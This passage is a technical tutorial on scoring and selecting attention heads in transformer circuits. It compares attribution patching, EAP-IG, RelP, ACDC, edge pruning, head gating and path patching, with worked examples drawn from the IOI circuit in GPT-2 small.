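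On the clean prompt $z = 6$, so the layer-1 head puts 99.8% of its attention on the right token. Patching in the layer-0 head's corrupted output lowers $z$ to −2 and the attention to 12%. The logit difference falls by 3.5, nearly all of its original value. But the slope of the logit difference at $z = 6$ is 0.01, so attribution patching predicts a fall of about 0.08 (0.01 × 8). The estimate is more than 40 times too small, and the layer-0 head would probably end up near the bottom of the ranking.

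Hanna and colleagues deal with this by averaging gradients along a path between the corrupted and clean prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. Five evenly spaced points give these slopes in the example:

| Position on the path | $z$ | Slope of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the way to clean | −0.4 | 0.96 |
| Two fifths | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| Three fifths | 2.8 | 0.22 |
| Four fifths | 4.4 | 0.05 |
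| Clean prompt | 6.0 | 0.01 |

The average slope is 0.39, which predicts a fall of 0.39 × 8 = 3.1, much closer to the true 3.5.

In this example the path follows the head's own output, so more points would bring the estimate as close to the true value as anyone likes. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts instead:

$$s(u \to v) = (a_u' - a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \mathrm{input}_v}\right|_{x' + \frac{k}{K}(x - x')}$$

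Here $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, and $K$ is the number of points, usually five. Blending the inputs scores all connections at once, but it also changes every head's output at the same time, so the average is no longer guaranteed to converge to the effect of patching one connection.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated with exact patching scores at above 0.8, always higher than EAP's. But their errors were hardly smaller than EAP's, and their ranking of all connections agreed less well with the exact ranking than EAP's did. EAP-IG did better among roughly the top 50 connections, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. On IOI, with logit difference as the measure, circuits from both estimates levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

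The exact path seems to matter less than taking gradients at points other than the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues found that averaging just the clean and corrupted gradients did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the path in *EAP-GP*. They found that for one IOI connection the gradient stayed near zero over the first and last fifths of the straight line. They let the path adapt to the model's gradients and reported gains in faithfulness of up to 17.7%. A flat stretch wastes some of the few points available, though it is not an error in itself, since the measure barely changes there.

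### Effects that cancel

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components: saturated attention and cancellation. As an example of cancellation, suppose replacing a head directly lowers the logit difference by 3, but a later head compensates by raising it by 2, so the true effect is −1. If the gradient overstates the compensation as 3, the estimated effect is 0.

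The fix for saturated attention computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from that point on. In the two-token example, this gives the correct fall of 3.5. The fix for cancellation repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If a pass blocks the layer with the compensating head, its estimate shows the direct effect.

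Kramár and colleagues use these estimates to choose which components to patch exactly. Patching the highest-scoring ones reveals any that scored too high. Important components may also have scored too low, so they patch random subsets of the remainder to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

### From connection scores to head scores

Ranking heads from connection scores requires combining the scores for each head. The signed sum of a head's outgoing scores is its ordinary attribution-patching score, because the gradient at the head's output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds. For example, the head with the estimated effect of −2.2 might have three outgoing connections, with scores of −3.0, +1.0 and −0.2.

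Adding absolute values instead gives 4.2. This total does not predict the effect of removing the head, but it helps avoid missing a head whose effects on different components cancel. It also favours heads with many connections. In the two-layer model with 16 heads per layer, a layer-0 head has 51 outgoing connections and a layer-1 head has two, so small errors could add up and raise a layer-0 head's rank. Including incoming connections makes the counts almost equal, at 54 and 56, but most of a layer-1 head's total then measures what it receives rather than what it contributes. Signed sums seem the better default, with absolute sums as a check for heads whose effects cancel.

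### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the difference between the corrupted and clean outputs used in attribution patching, but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining a network's predictions. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network and divides each component's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. In practice, this is a backward pass that treats some factors, such as the divisor in layer normalisation, as constants. RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

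In GPT-2 small, replacing plain attribution patching with RelP raised the correlation with exact patching from 0.195 to 0.992 for MLP outputs. For attention outputs, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962, and in Pythia-70M it barely changed, from 0.981 to 0.986. Someone who only wants to rank heads in a small model therefore gains little from RelP. In GPT-2 large, however, the correlation for attention outputs was 0.461 with plain attribution patching and 0.965 with RelP.

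Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use a special rule for attention in these tests, so their version of RelP would not fix the saturated example. An optional rule treats attention weights as constants. This would be worse for finding early heads, because a previous-token head that acts only by changing where an induction head attends would score zero.

### Scores that need no patching

O'Neill and Bui score heads using only their outputs, without removing any part of the model or measuring its answer. They save every head's output on five prompts that the model can complete and five corrupted ones that it cannot, averaging over token positions. They then train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each output as a few active features, and label each output with the index of its most active feature. A head's score is the number of distinct labels that appear only on the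 uncorrupted prompts, optionally divided by its total number of distinct labels. For example, a head with labels 17 and 42 on uncorrupted prompts and 42 and 8 on corrupted ones scores 1/3 with the division. They then apply a softmax to the scores and use a cut-off to choose which heads to keep.

The whole procedure takes less than 15 seconds for GPT-2 small. On three tasks, it matched the heads in published circuits better than Michel and colleagues' gradient score, Conmy and colleagues' search, and a method that learns which parts to keep. It also found the heads in the IOI circuit that lower the right answer's score, which other methods had struggled to detect.

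O'Neill and Bui's scores pick out heads whose outputs differ between the two kinds of prompt, even when the difference doesn't affect the answer. A layer-0 head that attends to the changed word may well get a new label even if no later component uses its output. The scores are therefore a quick way to find candidates, but patching has to confirm them.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) use paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts. They take gradients with respect to each head's value and output matrices, find the directions within each layer that the gradients share across prompts, and score each head by how much it contributes to those directions. On IOI, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the published circuit. The score uses the answer through the loss, but a large gradient shows only that changing a head's weights would affect the loss. It does not measure the effect of removing the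 head.

### How far the methods disagree

The choice of score can change most of the resulting circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG and RelP in models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, counting heads and whole MLPs as components. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. At that index, two sets of 20 components would share seven or eight. This is still more than chance, since two random sets that each contain a tenth of the components would have an index of about 0.05. But EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so the method mattered more than the task.

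Much of the disagreement may come from MLPs and model size rather than from attention heads. EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models were more than 90% MLPs. But in GPT-2 small, attribution patching and RelP both correlate so strongly with exact patching for attention outputs that their correlation with each other must be at least 0.88. The study did not use exact patching to check which circuits were more accurate, so the low overlap is a reason to distrust an unchecked ranking from either method.

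### Which score to use

There is little reason to estimate patching effects in a 32-head model rather than measure them exactly. Patching every head in both directions takes 66 forward passes per prompt pair, or 6,600 for 100 prompt pairs. Patching all 496 pairs of heads in one direction takes about 50,000 passes for the same prompts. Exact patching of whole heads is still practical in GPT-2 small, where patching in both directions takes 29,000 passes for 100 prompt pairs.

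Estimates are worth using when a researcher wants to separate token positions, score connections or study a much larger model. For heads, Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching with exact attention weights when averaging over many prompts. If false positives matter, they recommend following this with exact patching of the top candidates. RelP is the better starting point when the ranking includes MLPs, or when the model is so large that ordinary gradients become unreliable for attention too.

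## From scores to a set of heads

A head's score usually measures how much the model's performance drops when only that head is removed. A circuit has to work with nearly everything else removed, and a head can matter much more or much less then. The ten highest-scoring heads therefore may not be the best set of ten.

### Why the top scorers can be the wrong set

Suppose a model has only four heads (the numbers are invented). Heads A and B can each supply the right answer, which adds 4 to the logit difference if at least one of them is present. Head C subtracts 1 and head D adds 1, so the full model's logit difference is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4.

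Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the answer, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Removing C or D changes the logit difference by 1, so C and D rank at the top by effect size, while A and B score zero.

| Heads kept | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| C and D (the top two) | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.25 |
| A | 4 | 1 |
| A and D | 5 | 1.25 |
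| All four | 4 | 1 |

Testing pairs would reveal that A and B are redundant. It would not reveal a larger redundant group, such as the four layer-0 heads in a 51-million-parameter model that the next section describes. Testing every group of four in a 32-head model would mean testing 35,960 groups.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats this as a problem of logic gates. A and B form an OR gate, since either is enough. Two heads that are useless without each other, like the previous-token head and the induction head, form an AND gate, and heads whose effects simply add up form an ADDER. As in the earlier patching examples, noising can miss members of an OR gate and denoising can miss members of an AND gate, but both find every member of an ADDER. The smallest set that can do the task contains only one member of each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal stops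 the model from doing the task contains every member of each OR gate but only one member of each AND gate. Anyone selecting heads therefore has to decide which of these two sets to look for.

Redundancy is less clear-cut in trained models. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the recipient's name to the output in the IOI task, yet Wang and colleagues found that removing all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Backup heads partly explain this. Four of them (L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10) behave much like name movers, and two more (L10H2 and L11H9) attend equally to both names and raise the scores of both. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that L10H6 directly added 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers were removed, compared with 0.01 for a random head.

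Heads that oppose the answer are another part of the explanation. L10H7 and L11H10 normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted. When the name movers are removed, these two heads have less to suppress, so they lower the right name's score less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to them. The name movers' output also normally draws the backup heads' attention away from the name, so removing it lets the backup heads attend to the name and raise its score.

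This compensation also occurs outside the IOI task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) resampled single heads in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of its training text and found that later layers partly made up for the loss of many heads. It found the same imperfect repair in other model families and sizes.

A dormant backup head will therefore rank low on most scores. Its attention pattern can help identify it, but only if the mechanism is known well enough to predict which token the head would attend to. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, attention to the recipient's name separated IOI backups from other heads with a score of 0.96 (0.5 is chance), which was better than removing heads one at a time.

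### Top-k and thresholds

The simplest way to turn scores into a set is to keep the *k* highest-scoring heads, or every head above a cut-off. Besides *k* or the cut-off, the only choice is whether to use signed scores or their absolute values. Signed scores leave out heads that push the output away from the answer, while absolute values can fill a small set with them.

Both versions miss heads whose importance depends on other heads. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) kept the roughly 6% of connections in GPT-2 small with the highest EAP scores on IOI. The circuit lacked some of the S-inhibition heads, which stop the name movers from copying the wrong name. S-inhibition heads act only through the name movers, and the missing ones had individual scores too low to be included.

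### Removing connections one at a time

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, avoids relying on a fixed ranking by measuring each removal in the partly pruned model:

1. Start with the whole model and visit its components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
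3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence from the full model. If the increase is below a threshold τ, leave the connection out permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Continue until no connections remain to test.

In the four-head example, the same procedure applied to whole heads would remove B without any loss. Without B, the model would fail if A were also removed, so A would stay. This is a clear improvement on choosing the top two heads, but the choice between A and B depends only on which one the algorithm tests first. Conmy and colleagues tested later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones, and in one of their cases the order changed the result.

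The threshold also gives little control over the total damage. Each removal can raise the KL divergence by just under τ, so 30,000 removals at τ = 0.001 could in principle raise it by nearly 30. Most removals change almost nothing, but researchers still need to try several thresholds and test each finished circuit.

ACDC is also poor at recovering opposing heads. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference as the measure, removing such a head looked like an improvement, and the search failed to recover the opposing heads in the IOI circuit. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds, which also kept many other connections.

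### Better selection from the same scores

Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores and changed how they chose connections from them. One of their methods deals with scores that change sign from one sample of prompts to another. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of connections with non-negligible scores had both positive and negative scores across 10 samples. The method resamples the prompts with replacement 10 times, scores every connection each time, and keeps a connection only if the interval

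$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

lies entirely on one side of a cut-off near zero. Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the connection's 10 scores.

This filter is more lenient than it looks because the spread across resamples already estimates the uncertainty in the score, so dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval too narrow. A connection with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2 would pass, with an interval from about 0.26 to 1.74, even though its score would be negative in roughly one resample in five.

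Another change replaces greedy selection, which works backwards from the output and adds the highest-ranked connections to components already in the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues used integer programming to find the best-scoring circuit of a given size:

$$\max \sum_e a_e x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k, \qquad x_e \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $a_e$ is the score of connection $e$, and $x_e$ is 1 if the circuit includes it. Further constraints require every component in the circuit, except the input and output, to have at least one incoming and one outgoing connection.

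The chosen combinations of methods beat the greedy baseline on eight of twelve test scores, but the gains were small. For IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD, the distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes, fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. In validation tests on the same task, the sign filter alone raised CPR from 2.93 to 3.19 but more than doubled CMD, from 0.041 to 0.097. The filter is therefore better suited to finding helpful connections than to reproducing the model.

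Integer programming was much better than the greedy method at maximising the total score, but its circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores are the limiting factor. Adding up scores also assumes that the heads' effects are independent. In the four-head example, A and B both score zero, so even a perfect optimiser cannot raise the total by including either.

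### Learned masks

Learned masks let an optimiser try many combinations at once. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each connection from component $j$ to component $i$ a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. The input to component $i$ becomes

$$\sum_j \left[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\right]$$

where $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the clean prompt as the masked model runs, and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the KL divergence from the full model low. A penalty pushes the masks towards removing a target share of connections, and this target rises during training. At the end, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns each mask into a yes or no. The researchers also had to add a mask for each whole component, because with connection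 masks alone the method had trouble reaching very small circuits.

"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compares three methods on IOI prompts built from 30 templates. Each method used 200 prompts for the search and removed about 96.6% of the connections in GPT-2 small. Edge Pruning reached a KL divergence of 0.25 in 46 minutes, ACDC reached 0.92 in more than five hours, and EAP reached 3.47 in 21 seconds. For comparison, guessing between the two names would give 0.69. Edge Pruning could match an ACDC circuit with less than half as many connections, although the methods were much closer on prompts from a single template.

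Gu and colleagues combined EAP and Edge Pruning. They discarded the least promising connections with a loose EAP cut-off, then learned masks over the rest. The combined method kept the S-inhibition heads L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. The circuit's logit difference was 3.42, close to the 3.48 from Edge Pruning alone, and the search took 26 minutes instead of 49. They tested only IOI in GPT-2 small and did not tune the cut-off.

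A low KL divergence gives the optimiser no reason to keep both A and B. DiscoGP, the method that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, adds a term for this:

$$L = L_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term rewards the circuit for giving the same answers as the full model, and the last penalises its size. The middle term rewards the *rest* of the model for being unable to tell the possible answers apart. If the circuit includes A but not B, the rest of the model can still do the task, so this term favours including both.

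DiscoGP can mask connections alone, or connections together with individual weights. On IOI in GPT-2 small, masking both kept 2.0% of the connections, 17.3% of the components and 1.8% of the weights. The circuit was right on every test prompt, and the rest of the model scored 49.2%, which is about chance. Masking whole heads and MLPs required keeping far more of the components, 83.9%, to reach 99.2% accuracy. Yu and colleagues tested all circuits with zero ablation. ACDC's circuit scored only 51.6%, but this test put it at a disadvantage because ACDC had searched with values from corrupted prompts.

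Masks are trained, so they may assemble a circuit that the original model does not use. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running several methods on models whose weights they had reset. Mask learning with zero ablation and ranking heads by gradient could both still bring the circuit's output closer to the reset model's. The researchers took this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that do not exist.

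### Gates that label heads

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) give each head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. They first fit the gates so that the model predicts the right text as well as possible. Starting from those values, they fit the gates twice more, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. A head is facilitating if its gate stays high both times, and interfering if its gate stays low both times. It is irrelevant if its gate moves whichever way the pressure pushes it.

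The method needs no corrupted prompts, takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters, and gives opposing heads a separate label. Nam and colleagues switched off heads in the order of these scores. Performance fell when the heads were facilitating, rose when they were interfering and barely changed when they were irrelevant. However, closing a gate is a form of zero ablation, so it has the drawbacks already described.

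Redundant heads make the labels unstable. When the fit pushes gates towards 0 in the four-head model, it can close either A's gate or B's, so one head looks facilitating and the other irrelevant. A new random seed may swap them. Nam and colleagues repeated the fit with 10 seeds in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On syntax tasks, 68–73% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but only 0.7–1.5% were facilitating in all ten. Labels were more stable on mathematics tasks, where 18–38% of heads were facilitating in every run.

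The models therefore seem to contain many different sets of heads that are each enough for the syntax tasks, and a single run finds only one. To check whether a head belongs to any such set, Nam and colleagues take its highest facilitating score across 10 or 20 runs. This test is permissive, since more than two-thirds of heads would pass it on syntax.

### A learned pruning policy

ACDC and learned masks start from scratch for every task. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train one pruning policy for many tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first reduces the model's roughly 32,000 connections to 3,000 candidates. At each step, the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, remove all of one component's remaining outgoing connections, or stop. The reward is higher for smaller circuits, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness drops below a target.

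Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours, though these were four variants each of three tasks: IOI, comparing years, and completing Python documentation. Khadka tested it on seven new behaviours. The table gives the number of connections in each circuit, with faithfulness in brackets, for all three training tasks and two of the new behaviours. Faithfulness is based on KL divergence, where 1 is a perfect match with the full model and 0 is a model with every connection cut. The aim was to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9.

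| Task | ACDC | Greedy selection from EAP-IG scores | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Comparing years | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Python documentation | 502 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 3,000 (just under 0.90) | 290 (0.92) |
| Capital cities | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit on nine of the ten tasks in the full comparison but never reached 0.9 on the capital cities. It took between 3,400 and 20,000 forward passes per task, compared with about 2,500 for the policy. But training the policy took around 600,000 passes, so the policy would have to be used on about 100 tasks before it saved any compute. The policy's results on new tasks also came after about 40,000 passes of extra training per task, which is more than ACDC uses. For a single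 task in GPT-2 small, ACDC or a learned mask is the better choice.

MechRL also provides evidence against simply taking the top-scoring connections. Its circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-scoring connections on nine of ten tasks, after the extra training on all ten. Between 30% and 50% of the connections it kept were outside the top-scoring set, and deleting these lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten tasks.

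### Repairing a set with local search

Another option is to start from a thresholded set and test changes to it. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, did this in Gemma-2 9B, a much larger model with 672 heads. The task was off-by-one addition, in which the model sees examples like "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and should then answer "3+3=" with 7. Path patching with a 2% cut-off gave a circuit of 18 heads.

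Their measure was the score of the ordinary answer, 6, minus the score of the off-by-one answer, 7. It averaged 7.17 when the examples showed ordinary addition and −1.26 when they were off by one. With only the 18 heads intact, the off-by-one examples gave 0.56, so the circuit recovered

$$\frac{7.17 - 0.56}{7.17 - (-1.26)} = 78.4\%$$

of the change. That sounds respectable, but 0.56 is above zero, so on average the circuit still preferred the ordinary answer.

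Ye and colleagues then added each of the remaining heads to the circuit, one at a time, and measured the change in recovery. Seven heads changed it by more than 1.5 percentage points:

| Head | Change in recovery when added alone (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| L37H6 | +3.13 |
| L38H8 | +2.33 |
| L40H0 | +2.29 |
| L37H4 | +1.96 |
| L24H9 | +1.86 |
| L32H4 | +1.67 |
| L36H6 | −3.44 |

Adding the six helpful heads at once raised recovery to 89%, and adding L36H6 as well cut it to 82%. These figures correspond to about −0.3 and +0.3 on the original measure, so the six heads shifted the average to favour the off-by-one answer, and the seventh reversed that shift.

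The effects of adding heads individually only roughly predicted their effects in combination. The six individual gains add up to 13.2 points, but adding all six heads together gained 10.6. Adding L36H6 lowered the result by 3.4 points in the original circuit and by about 7 in the larger one. Its original path-patching score would not have shown that it was harmful either. In the full model, its direct effect on the output slightly favoured the off-by-one answer, while five of the six helpful heads slightly favoured the ordinary one. All of these effects were below the 2% cut-off.

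Local search can also miss heads. If heads A and B are redundant, adding B brings no gain once A is in the set, so the search leaves B out. It also leaves out two heads that are useless without each other, because adding either one alone does nothing. In a 32-head model, testing removals, swaps and additions of pairs takes little compute.

### Choosing the size

All of these methods have some setting that controls the size of the set. The usual way to choose is to build sets of many sizes, measure each one's recovery and plot it against the number of heads. A 32-head model might give this curve, again with invented numbers:

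| Heads kept | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Eight heads is a sensible choice here. The next two raise faithfulness by only 0.02, so there is no good reason to include them if it varies by 0.05 between samples of prompts. The jump between four and six heads suggests that the added heads depend on each other or on heads already in the set, so a cut-off of five might split up a pair. The value above 1 at 14 heads probably means that some opposing heads are still missing, so someone who wants to reproduce the model should choose the size at which the curve settles near 1, not the size at which it peaks.

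A search can overfit to the prompts it uses, so it is best to choose the set of heads on some prompts and draw the curve on others, as Bhaskar and colleagues did. The same plot should also show accuracy, to catch cases like the 18-head off-by-one circuit.

Some curves have an obvious bend. Yu and colleagues found that their IOI circuits stayed almost perfectly accurate down to about 15% of the components or 1% of the connections, then got worse. Other curves rise slowly all the way. Khadka left induction out of the MechRL experiments because a faithful circuit in GPT-2 small required about 16,000 of the top-ranked connections, half of those in the model. A slow rise could mean that the behaviour is spread across the model or that the ranking is poor. Trying another selection method on the same task can help show which explanation is right.

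## Finding heads in the early layers

Researchers can miss heads in the first few layers that affect the answer only through later heads. They can also mistakenly include early heads whose removal impairs the model generally rather than specifically on the task.

On the IOI prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model computes its answer at the last token, "for". An early head's output at the second "John" can therefore affect that answer only through a later head.

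Removing the whole head captures its indirect effect, along with everything else the head does. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu picked five heads in OLMo 1B for the task of continuing sequences such as days of the week. All five were in layer 0, and removing them cut accuracy from 80.5% to zero. But removing five random layer-0 heads also cut it by 57.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. In OLMoE 1B-7B, removing a chosen set that included two layer-0 heads lowered accuracy by only 2 points, while removing random sets from the same layers lowered it by 21 on average. Later layers depend so heavily on layer 0 that a large drop in accuracy from removing heads in that layer is weak evidence about any particular head.

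### Path patching

Wang and colleagues avoid the first mistake with path patching, which measures how much a head affects the answer through one chosen route. Suppose the head is L2H2 and the route goes through the keys of L5H5:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names. Save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again, but take L2H2's output from the three-name run. Hold every other head at its original output and let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Record the keys $\tilde{k}$ that L5H5 would now compute.
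3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only L5H5's keys to $\tilde{k}$. Let everything downstream respond, and measure the logit difference $m$.

The score for the route is

$$m(x;\ k_{\text{L5H5}} \leftarrow \tilde{k}) - m(x)$$

A large negative score means the model relies on what L2H2 contributes to those keys. Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks longer routes, such as one from L2H2 through L4H11 to L5H5. It doesn't block routes through MLPs, so a "direct" route between two heads can depend on an MLP outside the selected circuit.

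The three-name prompt helps find early heads because it contains no repeated name. A replacement from another IOI prompt would still carry the information that a name occurred twice, which could hide the heads that detect the repetition.

All heads share the first two forward passes, and each head needs two more. Scoring all 144 heads in GPT-2 small for one set of receiving components therefore takes up to 290 passes per prompt pair. Wang and colleagues averaged each score over more than 200 pairs.

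### From the answer back to layer 0

The receiving component can also be the final residual stream, so a researcher can start at the output and work backwards. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the logits at "for", and found only a few with large effects, all in the last layers. L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 raise the score of "Mary" relative to "John", while L10H7 and L11H10 lower it. The first three are the name movers, which give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the residual stream at various names through each head's value and output matrices. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

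The next step was to find what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". Path patching into their queries identified L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, the S-inhibition heads. Patching all four at once moved some of the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". These four heads attend from "for" to the second "John", with an average weight of 51%.

The S-inhibition heads carry information about both the repeated name and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the effects of the two by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Changing the name but not its position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the name but swapping the positions of the two names in the first clause lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Position therefore matters more, yet the S-inhibition heads do not attend to the name's first occurrence.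 Some earlier head must have added the position of that occurrence to the residual stream at the second occurrence.

Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values found four heads. L0H1 and L3H0 attend from the second "John" to the first and are called duplicate-token heads. L5H5 and L6H9 attend to "and", the token just after the first "John", which is typical of induction heads. Three more heads with less clear attention patterns, L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9, act through the S-inhibition heads' keys. L0H1 and L3H0 also act through those keys, but there they lower the logit difference. Removing either head measures the net effect of both routes, so the head can look less important than it is.

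One last step, into the induction heads' keys at "and", found L2H2 and L4H11. Both attend mainly to the previous token. With the backup heads from the previous section, this gives the full circuit:

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "and" | First "John" |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Second "John" | "and" |
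| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | "for" | Second "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | "for" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | "for" | Varies |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | "for" | "Mary" |

Nine of the 26 heads are in layers 0 to 6, and none of them was found by its direct effect on the answer. To check what the early heads supply, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with ones that carried the wrong position. This did at least 88% as much damage as the same change to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name while keeping the position did less than 8% as much. The early heads therefore seem to supply the position rather than the name.

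Because backward tracing works from later heads to earlier ones, missing a head also hides any earlier heads that act only through it. If the researchers had overlooked the S-inhibition heads, they would have had no reason to test the values that led them to L0H1. They also did not trace the first MLP, although knocking it out reverses the sign of the logit difference. And they did not check the weights to see whether the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens and copy positions, so that part of the explanation rests on attention patterns and patching.

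### How a previous-token head and an induction head combine

The induction heads find "and" the same way the one in the Dursley example finds "urs", by using the information a previous-token head has added at that token's position. The attention formula shows how the match works.

Let $i$ be the position of the second "John" and $j$ the position of "and", so the first "John" is at $j-1$. If the previous-token head attends only to $j-1$, it adds $W_O^{p} W_V^{p}\, x_{j-1}$ to the stream at $j$, where the superscript $p$ marks its matrices. Leaving out layer normalisation and other components, the induction head computes its attention score from

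$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot W_K\left(x_j + W_O^{p} W_V^{p}\, x_{j-1}\right)$$

The second term compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. If the trained matrices make this term large whenever the two tokens match, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) summarises the three ways one head can build on another. An earlier head can change a later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). The IOI circuit uses all three. Previous-token heads change the induction heads' keys, duplicate-token and induction heads change the S-inhibition heads' values, and S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries.

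*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by whether they continue repeated sequences of random tokens, as the head in the Dursley example continues a name. On the IOI prompt, such a head would predict "and" after the second "John". The circuit instead uses these heads' output to locate the first "John", a role one would not have predicted from the usual description of an induction head.

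Wang and colleagues tested the early heads on sequences of 100 random tokens, each sequence repeated once. L2H2 and L4H11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. L5H5 and L6H9 were among the top five for induction, and L0H1 and L3H0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token. These heads therefore behave similarly outside the IOI task. L0H10 did not stand out, so a search based only on random tokens would miss it. On ordinary text, it attends strongly to the current token, and attends to an earlier copy when the current token is a repeated name.

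There is some evidence that induction heads also depend on previous-token heads in larger models. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models with about a billion active parameters. Accuracy at continuing a repeated random pattern fell from 4.05% to 0% in Pythia 1B, from 1.00% to 0% in OLMo 1B and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE 1B-7B. These drops are consistent with that dependence, but the models were rarely right to begin with. The random-head control figures are also identical to the control figures for removing just three or four induction heads, so the control sets were probably not matched to the previous-token heads. Many of the previous-token heads are in the early layers, where a matched control is most important.

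### A shorter circuit for the same task

A model can solve IOI with a shorter chain. Adhikari trained small models without MLPs or layer normalisation on a symbolic version of the task, in which each sequence contains two names and then repeats one of them. A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50%, while a one-layer model with two heads reached perfect accuracy. One of the two heads raises the scores of both names, and the other mainly raises the correct name's score relative to the wrong one's. Their contributions roughly cancel for the wrong name and reinforce each other for the correct one.

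Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, then subtracted the first head's output from the second head's query, key or value input. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. Unlike in the induction pair, the second head therefore uses the first head's output mainly through its queries and values.

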